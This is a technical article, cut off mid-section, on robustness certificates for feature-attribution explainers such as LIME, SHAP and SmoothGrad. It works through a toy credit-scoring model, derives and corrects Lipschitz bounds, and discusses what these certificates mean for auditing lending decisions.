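# Robustness certificates for feature-attribution explanations and their use in auditing models

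## What feature attributions are, why they are unstable, and what a certificate promises

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each feature of a machine-learning model's input contributed to a single prediction. If a lender's model scores an applicant too low for a loan, the attribution might put most of the weight on high debt and a little on a short credit history. An explainer is a procedure that computes these scores for a given model and input. In 2017, researchers began to document that several widely used explainers can return very different attributions for two inputs that look the same to a person and get the same prediction. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the attribution stays within a stated limit for every change to the input up to a stated size.

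A deliberately tiny credit-scoring model is enough to show the problem. It has two inputs, income and savings, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is whichever is lower:

$$f(\text{income},\text{savings})=\min(\text{income},\text{savings}).$$

Ana has income 0.50 and savings 0.51, while Ben has income 0.51 and savings 0.50. A lender refuses them both because they score exactly 0.50, below its cut-off of 0.60. What reasons does the lender give each of them?

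### Five explainers

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It makes altered copies of the input by switching features off at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear function $g$ to the results, with more weight on the copies nearest the original:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

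Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros recording which features stayed on, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. If "off" means zero in the credit model, Ana scores 0.50 with both features on and 0 otherwise. If we drop the penalty and include each of the four on/off combinations equally often and with equal weight, each feature's attribution is 0.25. A real run draws its combinations at random, so its attributions will usually differ slightly from 0.25.

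SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Add the features one at a time, note how far the prediction moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

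$N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are present. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the gaps must be filled with either a baseline (a reference input that stands for "feature absent") or an average over other people's data. With a baseline of zero, adding income or savings alone does not raise the credit score, but adding the second feature raises it by 0.50. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25. The number of subsets in the sum doubles with every added feature, so general-purpose implementations estimate the sum by sampling.

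The plain gradient takes much less computation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximated an image classifier near one image by its tangent and used the size of each slope as the score for that pixel, $\phi_i=|\partial f/\partial x_i|$. The picture formed by these scores is called a saliency map. For Ana, a tiny change in income changes the score by the same amount and a tiny change in savings has no effect, so her attribution is (1, 0), while Ben's is (0, 1).

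SmoothGrad averages that gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging the slope over noisy copies of the input. They had plotted the slope for one pixel along a path so short that the images at its two ends looked identical, and the slope changed sharply even though the classifier was right at every step. In the credit model, averaging makes income's score the share of noisy copies in which income is the lower number. With $\sigma=0.1$ and exact averaging, Ana's scores are (0.53, 0.47).

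Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores sum to $f(x)-f(b)$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed the method to fix a defect of the plain gradient, which gives a feature zero where the model's output has flattened out, even if that feature alone brought the output to that level. The scores depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of the product $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature one half, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the second feature the whole score. In the credit model, income is the lower of the two values along the entire line from (0, 0) to Ana, so her scores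 are (0.50, 0).

| Explainer | Ana: income, savings | Ben: income, savings |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (balanced sample, no penalty) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| SHAP (baseline zero) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Plain gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| SmoothGrad ($\sigma=0.1$) | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients (baseline zero) | 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.50 |

Two of the five explainers give Ana and Ben opposite reasons for the same score. The plain gradient is correct here, because more savings would not raise Ana's score. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same minimum function to contrast their method with the Shapley rule behind SHAP, and they consider the choice between the two methods' answers somewhat subjective.

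### The first evidence

Smilkov and colleagues treated the jumps mostly as visual noise. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for the small change to an image's pixels that would alter the attribution most while leaving the predicted label the same. They found such changes for plain gradients, for Integrated Gradients and for DeepLIFT, a related method that passes contributions backwards through a network. They explain the jumps by creases like the one in the credit model, repeated many times. A deep network's output surface consists of roughly flat pieces, and near the line where two pieces meet, a small step can change the gradient's direction.

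Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, put a number on the problem. For each input $x$ they looked for the neighbour $x'$ with the largest change in explanation relative to the change in input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

On tabular data they set $\epsilon=0.1$, trained random forests (models that average many decision trees) on standard public datasets, and explained them with LIME and SHAP. They searched for unstable attributions with an optimiser limited to 40 explainer calls, and in the Boston housing data it found extremely close records with considerably different attributions. The COMPAS data on criminal defendants is categorical, so a tiny change means little, and they instead compared each record with its real neighbours in a test set of about 600. Overall they judged LIME and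 SHAP more prone to instability than the gradient-based explainers. The table above shows the reverse because its toy model makes LIME and SHAP look too stable.

The tabular result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a random forest is a step function, so its prediction can jump between neighbouring inputs, and an explanation that tracks the model should jump too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether anyone should expect stable explanations of an unstable model. Second, LIME gives different answers on repeated runs of the same input, so the change in explanation need not shrink with the change in input when the ratio is computed, and some of the measured instability may be LIME's own randomness. Neither objection applies to one of their image examples, in which a classifier gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for one picture and 0.7307 for a barely distinguishable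 copy, yet the two saliency maps were remarkably different.

### Lipschitz constants

The quantity in that estimate is a Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. The global version covers all pairs of inputs. A function $h$ has global constant $L$ if

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the model satisfies the global Lipschitz condition. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think this condition is wrong for an explainer, since two very different applicants have no reason to get similar explanations. They use a local version, in which the inequality holds only near a given point and $L$ depends on the point.

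A weaker, probabilistic version lets some pairs break the rule. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, draw two inputs from the data and require

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\ \big|\ \|x-x'\|\le r\,\big]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

When $\alpha=0$, no exceptions are allowed, which gives the ordinary definition. The corresponding property for explainers is astuteness, the probability that two inputs within distance $r$ get explanations no further apart than $\lambda$ times their distance. Such a guarantee applies to a population, so with $\alpha=0.01$, one in a hundred nearby pairs may break the limit, and applicants cannot tell from the definition whether theirs is one of them.

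The model and the explainer have separate constants, which can differ greatly. The credit model's constant is 1, so its score never moves further than the inputs do. The model's plain gradient has no finite constant. Ana and Ben are 0.014 apart and their gradients are 1.41 apart, a ratio of 100. If Ana and Ben were ten times closer, the ratio would be 1,000. A guarantee about the score therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the reasons, which is the title claim of *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026). The paper also notes that exact global constants are intractable for large networks, so a certificate has to use an upper bound or a smoothed explainer, whose constant follows from the smoothing.

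### What a certificate states

A certificate for explainer $\phi$ at input $x$ consists of a radius $r$, a limit $B$, and a proof that

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|\le B\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }\|x'-x\|\le r.$$

SmoothGrad on the credit model is simple enough to certify by hand. Income's score is $\Phi\big((\text{savings}-\text{income})/(\sigma\sqrt2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of $\Phi$ never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and applying this bound to both scores gives the explainer a global Lipschitz constant of $1/(\sigma\sqrt\pi)$, about 5.6 at $\sigma=0.1$. The attribution therefore moves by at most about 0.11 for any applicant and any input change of size up to 0.02.

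The same bound is vacuous at larger radii, meaning that it is true but rules out no change that was otherwise possible. The two scores are never negative and always sum to 1, so two attributions can be at most 1.41 apart, and the bound reaches 1.41 at a radius of 0.25. Doubling the noise halves the constant and doubles the useful radius, but it also pulls every applicant's attribution towards an even split.

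Other certificates cover a list drawn from the attribution scores. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies each pixel as inside or outside the top K percent for every input within a radius $R$ of the original, and abstains on pixels where the proof fails.

Many robustness assessments offer no such proof. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), for instance, adds random noise to an input $N$ times, measures how much the explanation changes each time, and subtracts the average change from 1. A score near 1 means that the explanation changed little on average in these trials, but a large change may still be possible.

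Random testing and certification can give very different results. Take an applicant with income 0.50 and savings 0.60. The plain gradient is (1, 0), but it flips to (0, 1) once income overtakes savings, and the smallest change that does this has size 0.071. Suppose an auditor samples uniformly from all changes of size up to 0.08. With two features, about one sample in 43 flips the gradient, so a hundred trials will probably find a flip. If we add eighteen features that don't affect the score and perturb all twenty, only about one sample in 90 million flips it. The auditor could run thousands of trials, see no flips, and report that the explanation is perfectly stable. A valid certificate of no change could cover only changes smaller than about 0.071.

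Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser to search for nearby inputs whose explanations change sharply, which finds cases that random sampling misses. The optimiser can still miss some, so, ignoring any randomness in the explainer, their estimate is a lower bound on the true local Lipschitz constant, while a certificate gives an upper bound.

### Three things that can vary

The reasons can also change when the applicant's data stays the same, because someone retrained the model or because the explainer used new random numbers.

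Lin and colleagues treat changes of input and changes of model as separate problems. The first is to bound $\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|$ when the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, and the second is to bound $\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|$ when the model changes from $f$ to $f'$. The model can change in this way even when nobody intends it. Many equally good models can fit the same data and still disagree about individuals, as *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes, and a different random seed in training can be enough to get from one to another. Suppose the lender's retrained model takes the average of income and savings instead of the lower of the two. Ana's score goes from 0.50 to 0.505. If most applicants have nearly equal income and savings, the two models will have almost the same accuracy, yet Ana's gradient goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect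 in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends training several models under controlled changes of seed and treating the cases on which they disagree as uncertain.

Most users run an explainer only once, so they can easily overlook the instability caused by its own sampling. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, call LIME unstable by design because each run generates a new neighbourhood, which can change a coefficient's size or even its sign. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping numerical features into five or more bins shifted LIME's scores no more than rerunning LIME on identical data did.

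How unstable SHAP is depends on the setting. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran explainers 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tabular datasets and measured how far down the ranking the features stayed clearly separated. For random forests on two of the datasets, SHAP returned practically identical values on every run, and its features stayed separated further down the ranking than LIME's in every case. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) used neural networks on five datasets, including German Credit. At a 5% error level, its test could not confirm even the top feature of a Shapley ranking on over a quarter of inputs. The number of samples per run probably explains much of the difference, since Conti and colleagues attribute SHAP's consistency to their large sample size. Fixing the random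 seed would make the attributions in either study repeatable but no more accurate.

Most certificates cover only changes to the input. They hold the model fixed and assume the explainer computes its averages exactly. Lin and colleagues also bound the effect of changing the model, but their main theorems still assume exact averages, and they cover sampling only in an appendix. If an explainer estimates its averages by sampling, a second run on the same applicant could move the scores by 0.1 even when the certified limit is 0.05.

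### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor checking the reasons a lender gives for its refusals has three things to find out:

- Would a near-identical applicant get the same reasons?
- Do the reasons describe what the model actually computes?
- Is the model behind the explanations the one that decides the applications?

A certificate addresses only stability, the property that similar inputs, such as two near-identical applicants, get similar explanations. It does not show that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe the model. An explainer that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every applicant would have a Lipschitz constant of zero and would pass at any radius without using the model. A certificate also does not show that the explained model is the deployed one. A lender could compute its explanations on a tidy model and make its decisions with another, and every certificate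 for the tidy model would remain valid.

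## LIME and SmoothGrad with a bound from averaging over noise

The SmoothGrad certificate above relied on an exact formula for a toy model with two inputs. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved a similar bound for any model with a bounded gradient and extended it to a simplified version of LIME. They describe this as the first proof that any variant of LIME is robust. The constant they published is too small, but the bound holds in the same form with a larger one. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME as most people run it, which is a bigger problem for an auditor.

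### C-LIME

Agarwal and colleagues call their version Continuous LIME, or C-LIME. It draws noisy copies $a$ of the input from a normal distribution centred on that input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear function by ordinary least squares:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)}\big[(f(a)-w^\top a-b)^2\big].$$

The coefficients $w$ are the attribution. The documentation of the LIME package shows how much C-LIME leaves out:

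| Step | LIME package, default for tables | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical features | Cut into four bins at the quartiles | Raw values |
| Noisy copies | Spread over the range of the training data | Centred on the input |
| Weight of each copy | Falls with distance | Equal |
| Fit | Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients | Ordinary least squares |
| Features reported | Up to 10 | All |

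Agarwal and colleagues drop the distance weights because Gaussian noise already favours copies near the input. They also drop the bins, which is the most important change because the proof fails with bins.

### Why C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree

SmoothGrad averages gradients, while C-LIME never looks at a gradient. With infinitely many copies they still return the same scores, by a result called Stein's lemma. With one feature, the normal density $p$ satisfies $p'(a)=-\frac{a-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(a)$, and integration by parts gives

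$$\mathbb E[f'(a)]=\int f'p=-\int f\,p'=\frac{\mathbb E[(a-x)f(a)]}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))}{\sigma^2}.$$

The left side is SmoothGrad. The right side is the slope of C-LIME's line, because a least-squares slope equals the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. With more features, each score is $\phi_i=\mathrm{cov}(a_i,f(a))/\sigma^2$. In the credit model, C-LIME therefore gives Ana the same scores as SmoothGrad at $\sigma=0.1$, (0.53, 0.47), while ordinary LIME gives her (0.25, 0.25). An auditor who can query a model but can't see its gradients can estimate SmoothGrad this way.

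Agarwal and colleagues state the equality for any function, but integration by parts fails when $f$ jumps. For example, a model with one input might output 0 below a cut-off and 1 above it. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the cut-off, so SmoothGrad returns zero, while C-LIME at the cut-off returns about $0.40/\sigma$. Random forests and boosted trees consist entirely of such steps, so the two explainers disagree on them and a bound based on the gradient doesn't apply.

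### The constant in Theorem 2

Suppose the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $M$. Theorem 2 of the paper then states that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, with exact averaging, both satisfy

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le\frac{M}{2\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

The proof uses the fact that SmoothGrad averages the gradient over a cloud of noisy copies of $x$. When $x$ moves a little, most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, and the overlapping parts contribute the same gradients to both averages. Two clouds whose centres are $0.2\sigma$ apart share 92% of their mass. At worst, the gradients on the other 8% point one way in the first cloud and the opposite way in the second, which changes the average by $2M\times0.08=0.16M$.

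The two clouds differ only along the line between their centres, so the number of features doesn't affect their overlap. The theorem therefore has no dimension term, although $M$ may well be larger for a model with more features.

At a distance of $0.2\sigma$, however, the published constant allows a change of only $0.10M$. The function $f(x)=M|x|$ shows that this is too little. Its gradient is $-M$ to the left of zero and $M$ to the right, so its SmoothGrad score is

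$$\phi(x)=M\big(2\Phi(x/\sigma)-1\big),\qquad \phi'(0)=\frac{2M}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx\frac{0.80\,M}{\sigma}.$$

Between $-0.1\sigma$ and $0.1\sigma$ the score changes by $0.16M$. The attributions for Ana and Ben also violate the published bound. Their gradients have length 1, so at $\sigma=0.1$ their attributions should be at most 0.071 apart, but they are 0.080 apart.

The slip is in Appendix A. Agarwal and colleagues bound the change by $M\int|p-q|$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the two clouds. They then set this integral equal to the total variation distance and apply Pinsker's inequality, which bounds that distance by $\|x-x'\|/(2\sigma)$ for two normal clouds. In the form of the inequality they use, the total variation distance is half the integral, so they lose a factor of two. Restoring it gives $M/\sigma$, and computing the overlap exactly gives the slightly better

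$$L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{M}{\sigma}\approx\frac{0.80\,M}{\sigma}.$$

No smaller constant can work for every model, because the model $M|x|$ attains this one. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) proved the same constant ten years earlier, for use in optimisation algorithms. Any radius certified with $M/(2\sigma)$ is too large and needs to be divided by 1.6. The rest of the theorem still holds, so the limit grows with the model's steepness, shrinks as the noise increases, and doesn't depend on the number of features.

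### The bound relative to the size of the explanation

When a model outputs a probability, adding more noise shrinks the explanation as well as the bound on how much it can change, so much of the apparent improvement in the certificate isn't real.

C-LIME's attribution is the gradient of the smoothed model, meaning the model averaged over the noise. *GREAT Score* (2023), which evaluates the robustness of classifiers, uses a lemma that limits this gradient to $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ when outputs lie between 0 and 1. Measuring the output from one half instead of from zero halves the limit, so the attribution is never longer than about $0.40/\sigma$. Dividing the certified change for an input change of size $r$ by this maximum length gives

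$$\frac{0.80\,Mr/\sigma}{0.40/\sigma}=2Mr .$$

Because the noise level cancels out of the bound, the certificate for $M=5$ and $r=0.02$ allows a change of at least a fifth of the attribution's length, however much noise the explainer adds. At $r=1/M$, the bound is vacuous.

Auditors rarely know $M$ for a neural network anyway. If the output is a probability, a short calculation avoids it. Along any direction, the attribution's rate of change in that same direction is $\mathbb E[f(a)(t^2-1)]/\sigma^2$, where $t$ is the noise in that direction in units of $\sigma$. The worst possible $f$ equals 1 where $t^2>1$ and 0 elsewhere, and therefore

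$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}}\,\frac{\|x-x'\|_2}{\sigma^2}\approx\frac{0.48}{\sigma^2}\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

This version needs no gradient, so it also covers C-LIME on a random forest. It is tighter than the gradient-based bound once $\sigma$ exceeds about $0.61/M$. Relative to the longest possible attribution, the limit is $1.2\,r/\sigma$, so here more noise does tighten the bound, but it also averages over a wider region and may hide what the model does near the applicant.

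### Sampling error

All of these bounds assume infinitely many copies. For a run with $n$ copies, Agarwal and colleagues give sample sizes that keep the error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For SmoothGrad they require

$$n\ge C\Big(\frac{M}{\epsilon}\Big)^2\ln\frac{d}{\delta},$$

and for C-LIME, on a model with outputs between $-1$ and 1,

$$n\ge \frac{C\,d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\!\big(\epsilon\sigma^2,\ \epsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|,\ \|x\|,\ 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}.$$

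The constant $C$ has no stated value, so neither formula gives an actual number of copies. The dependence on $\|x\|$ in the C-LIME formula looks like an artefact of the proof, which uses the formula for a line through the origin. If the fit includes an intercept, its slopes don't depend on where the scale's zero lies. For a typical input with 15 standardised features, $\sigma=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the C-LIME formula gives about $128{,}000\,C$ copies.

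The experiments needed far fewer. Agarwal and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on three datasets:

- 1,000 simulated points in two clusters
- 10,503 records of Polish companies, with bankruptcy as the outcome and 15 features
- 12,330 online shopping sessions, with a purchase as the outcome and 11 features

They discarded the categorical columns of the two real datasets and standardised the rest. At $\sigma=1$, SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely from about 100 copies on all three datasets. To test robustness, they drew ten random neighbours of each test input, about 0.1 standard deviations away in each feature, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. The average of this change over the test set fell towards zero as the number of copies grew. SmoothGrad levelled off at around 200 copies, sooner than C-LIME and at a lower value.

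These results are weak evidence of how tight the theorem is. A test of ten random neighbours can easily miss the worst one. The plots also show raw distances, and noise with $\sigma=1$ is as wide as the data, so the explanation vectors are short and the distances between them can't be large. On the bankruptcy data, smaller noise made both explainers look robust with fewer copies, although Theorem 2 implies the opposite for exact averages. The likely reason is that the test mostly measured sampling error, which is smaller when the copies lie closer together.

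In the credit model, Ana's income score is a share of the 100 copies, so it has a standard error of 0.05, like a poll of 100 people. Two runs on Ana typically return attributions about 0.1 apart. For an input change of 0.02, the certified limit worked out earlier for this model is 0.11, so rerunning the explainer changes her attributions by about as much as that input change is allowed to. Reducing the difference between runs to 0.01 takes 10,000 copies.

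LIME's own sampling error can be much worse, at least on images. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME twice on one picture with 16,384 copies each time, and the two explanations had a Jaccard index (an overlap score from 0 to 1) below 0.4. They traced the problem to the distance weights. With 20 image regions and the default kernel width of 0.25, a copy with half its regions switched off gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. A copy with one region off gets about $10^{-7}$, and copies with at most one region off occur about twice in 100,000 draws. Almost every sample therefore contributes almost nothing, and the penalty on the coefficients pulls the explanation towards zero. GLIME builds the weights into the sampling and reaches the same final explanation with many fewer copies.

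LIME's default kernel for tables is much wider, so the weights cause fewer problems, but reruns still disagree somewhat. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, with binning switched off and 5,000 copies per run, the median rank correlation between two LIME runs on the same person was 0.944, compared with 0.997 for SHAP.

### Why default LIME has no such bound

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what the default package's explanations converge to as the number of copies grows. For each copy, LIME picks one of the four bins at random for every feature and then draws a value inside that bin. The linear fit uses only whether each feature of the copy is in the same bin as the applicant's. Two applicants who share every bin therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if their exact values differ. Applicants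 on either side of a bin boundary can get very different explanations.

This happens even when the model is a straight line. For a linear model with coefficient $\lambda_j$ on feature $j$ and $p$ bins, Garreau and von Luxburg derive

$$\phi_j=\lambda_j\cdot\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}\big(\mu_{j,b^*}-\mu_{j,b}\big),$$

where $\mu_{j,b}$ is the average sampled value in bin $b$ and $b^*$ is the applicant's bin. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the coefficient on income is 1. The four bins average 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the income score is $-0.50$, $-0.17$, $0.17$ or $0.50$ depending on the bin. It is reasonable for a below-average income to count against someone. But an applicant with income 0.499 gets $-0.17$ and one with 0.501 gets $0.17$, and the gap stays the same however close the two incomes are. The ratio of the changes has no upper limit, so no Lipschitz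 constant exists. C-LIME would give both applicants a score of 1.

The number of bins also affects the scores. With five bins instead of four, an applicant in the middle bin gets an income score of zero, whatever weight the model puts on income.

Ana and Ben have the same problem. If incomes and savings are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, the middle boundary is at 0.50, so Ana's income falls just below it and her savings just above. Default LIME with all features kept gives her about $-0.05$ for income and $0.12$ for savings, and it swaps the two values for Ben.

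Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that these jumps may explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured. Khan and colleagues, whose astuteness guarantees cover several other explainers, acknowledge that tabular LIME with binning would not be astute, no matter how smooth the model is. They still measured higher astuteness for LIME than for SHAP on neural networks across all four datasets they took from the OpenXAI benchmark. However, astuteness permits exceptions. It also compares raw distances, so an explainer with smaller scores looks more stable.

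Neighbours separated by a bin boundary can be common. For example, with 20 independent features spread evenly from 0 to 1, two applicants 0.1 apart in a random direction are separated by at least one boundary about two times in three.

Default LIME has a proven bound for changes to the model. Garreau and von Luxburg show that if two models' outputs never differ by more than $\eta$, their explanations differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\eta$. With 20 features and default settings, the multiple is about 24, so models that agree to within 0.01 everywhere have explanations at most 0.24 apart. This bound is quite loose. A least-squares fit can't account for more variance than the difference between the two models' outputs contains, which reduces the multiple to about 2.3.

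Their sample-size guarantee is even looser. It requires more than $10^{22}$ copies for 20 features, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The package uses 5,000 by default, which was enough in their experiments for the average over repeated runs to match the theory.

### What users of the default package can claim

Someone who runs LIME with its default settings can't cite Theorem 2, with either constant, but they can claim that, apart from sampling noise, the explanation doesn't change until some feature crosses a bin boundary. The distance to the nearest boundary is a certified radius, and anyone with the bin boundaries can compute it. This radius is usually tiny. With 20 evenly spread features, half of all applicants are within 0.006 of a boundary. Inside the radius, the explanation is stable because it doesn't depend on the applicant's exact values.

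Recent work on LIME's stability mostly offers modifications and tests. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, sorted the published modifications by the five problems they address, one of which is stability. They note that a user who sees an explanation change can't tell which part of the process caused it. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores LIME's stability on business data, where a higher score means more stable. On German Credit, the score is 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. The score can help users choose between models, but it isn't a certificate. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) provides a certificate that works with LIME, but it covers only whether the prediction stays the same when more features are revealed, and the attribution scores may still change.

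The package can come close to C-LIME if the user turns off binning, centres the samples on the applicant, gives every copy equal weight, keeps all the features, and replaces ridge regression with an unpenalised fit. The noise on each feature then has that feature's standard deviation in the training data, which is $\sigma=1$ on standardised features. If all the features are numerical and the output is a probability, the gradient-free bound above applies, and an input change of 0.1 can move the exact attribution by at most 0.048. However, with 20 features and 5,000 copies, sampling error alone can make two runs on the same applicant differ by about 0.045. An auditor therefore needs many more copies than the default to detect a change as small as the certified bound.

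## SHAP with a bound taken from the model's own smoothness

The bounds for SmoothGrad and C-LIME come from noise that the explainer adds. SHAP doesn't need this noise because each SHAP score is already an average of differences between predictions, so the scores change slowly with the input if the predictions do. Lin and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both proved a theorem of this kind, with the same constant. Both groups concede that the bound is loose, but for SHAP much of the looseness is easy to remove.

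### From predictions to scores

Suppose the explainer fills the gaps with a baseline. Write $v_x(S)$ for the model's output when the features in $S$ keep applicant $x$'s values and the others take the baseline's. For a second applicant $x'$ and the same $S$, the two inputs differ only inside $S$. If the model has global Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$|v_x(S)-v_{x'}(S)|\le L\,\|x_S-x'_S\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

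The SHAP score of feature $i$ is a weighted average of the differences $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, with weights that sum to 1. At worst the two predictions in a difference move in opposite directions, so the difference changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$, and the average can't change by more than that either. If all $d$ scores move this far, the attribution vector moves $\sqrt d$ times as far:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

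The argument also works if the explainer fills the gaps by averaging over other people's data, because averaging doesn't make a function steeper.

In the credit model $L=1$ and $d=2$, so the constant is 2.83. Ana and Ben are 0.014 apart, so their attributions can differ by at most 0.04, though the attributions are in fact identical. SHAP with a zero baseline gives each feature half the score, so the true constant is 0.71, a quarter of the bound.

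Lin and colleagues prove the result for a whole family of explainers that remove features and compare predictions. Their Theorem 1 multiplies one factor for how the explainer removes features by another for how it summarises the predictions:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le g(\text{removal})\cdot h(\text{summary})\cdot\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

With a baseline or an average over everyone's data, $g=L$. The summary factor depends on the method:

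| Method | Score of a feature | $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Weighted average of its contributions to all subsets | $2\sqrt d$ |
| Banzhaf value | Plain average of the same contributions | $2\sqrt d$ |
| Leave-one-out | Full prediction minus the prediction without it | $2\sqrt d$ |
| RISE | Average prediction when it is present | $\sqrt d$ |

### SHAP doesn't need the factor $\sqrt d$

The $\sqrt d$ appears because the proof assumes the worst case for each feature separately. But all the scores come from the same $2^d$ predictions. Raising $v(S)$ raises the scores of the features in $S$ and lowers the scores of those outside it, so no single set of changes is the worst case for every feature.

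A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in $v(S)$, and let $u$ be any direction of length 1 whose entries sum to zero. The change in the attribution along $u$ is

$$u\cdot\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)=\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\ \operatorname*{avg}_{|S|=s}\ \big(\bar u_S-\bar u_{N\setminus S}\big)\,\Delta(S),$$

where $\bar u_S$ is the average of $u$ over the features in $S$. Over all subsets of size $s$, the square of the bracket averages $\frac{d}{(d-1)\,s\,(d-s)}$. The square of $\Delta(S)$ averages at most $L^2\|x-x'\|^2\,s/d$, because a subset of size $s$ contains on average a share $s/d$ of the squared input change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality each term is at most $L\|x-x'\|/\sqrt{(d-1)(d-s)}$. The one remaining direction, in which all the scores move together, adds at most $L\|x-x'\|/\sqrt d$. For two or more features this gives

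$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2\,\sqrt{\frac1d+\frac1{d-1}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\frac1{\sqrt k}\Big)^{2}}\;<\;2L\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

The constant is $1.41L$ for four features and $1.71L$ for twenty, and it stays below $2L$ for any number of features. The published formula gives $4L$ for four features and $8.94L$ for twenty.

For the Banzhaf value, a bound of $2L$ follows from a matrix norm that Lin and colleagues list but don't use in their theorem. Leave-one-out scores all share the full prediction, which can rise while the $d$ other predictions fall. With twenty features, one can build a model whose leave-one-out attribution moves by $8.83L$ times the input change. SHAP therefore has a much better worst case than leave-one-out, although the published formula gives them the same constant.

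### Removal by the conditional distribution

Some versions of SHAP fill the gaps using only people who resemble the applicant in the known features. If the explainer keeps Ana's income and removes her savings, it averages over the savings of people with her income:

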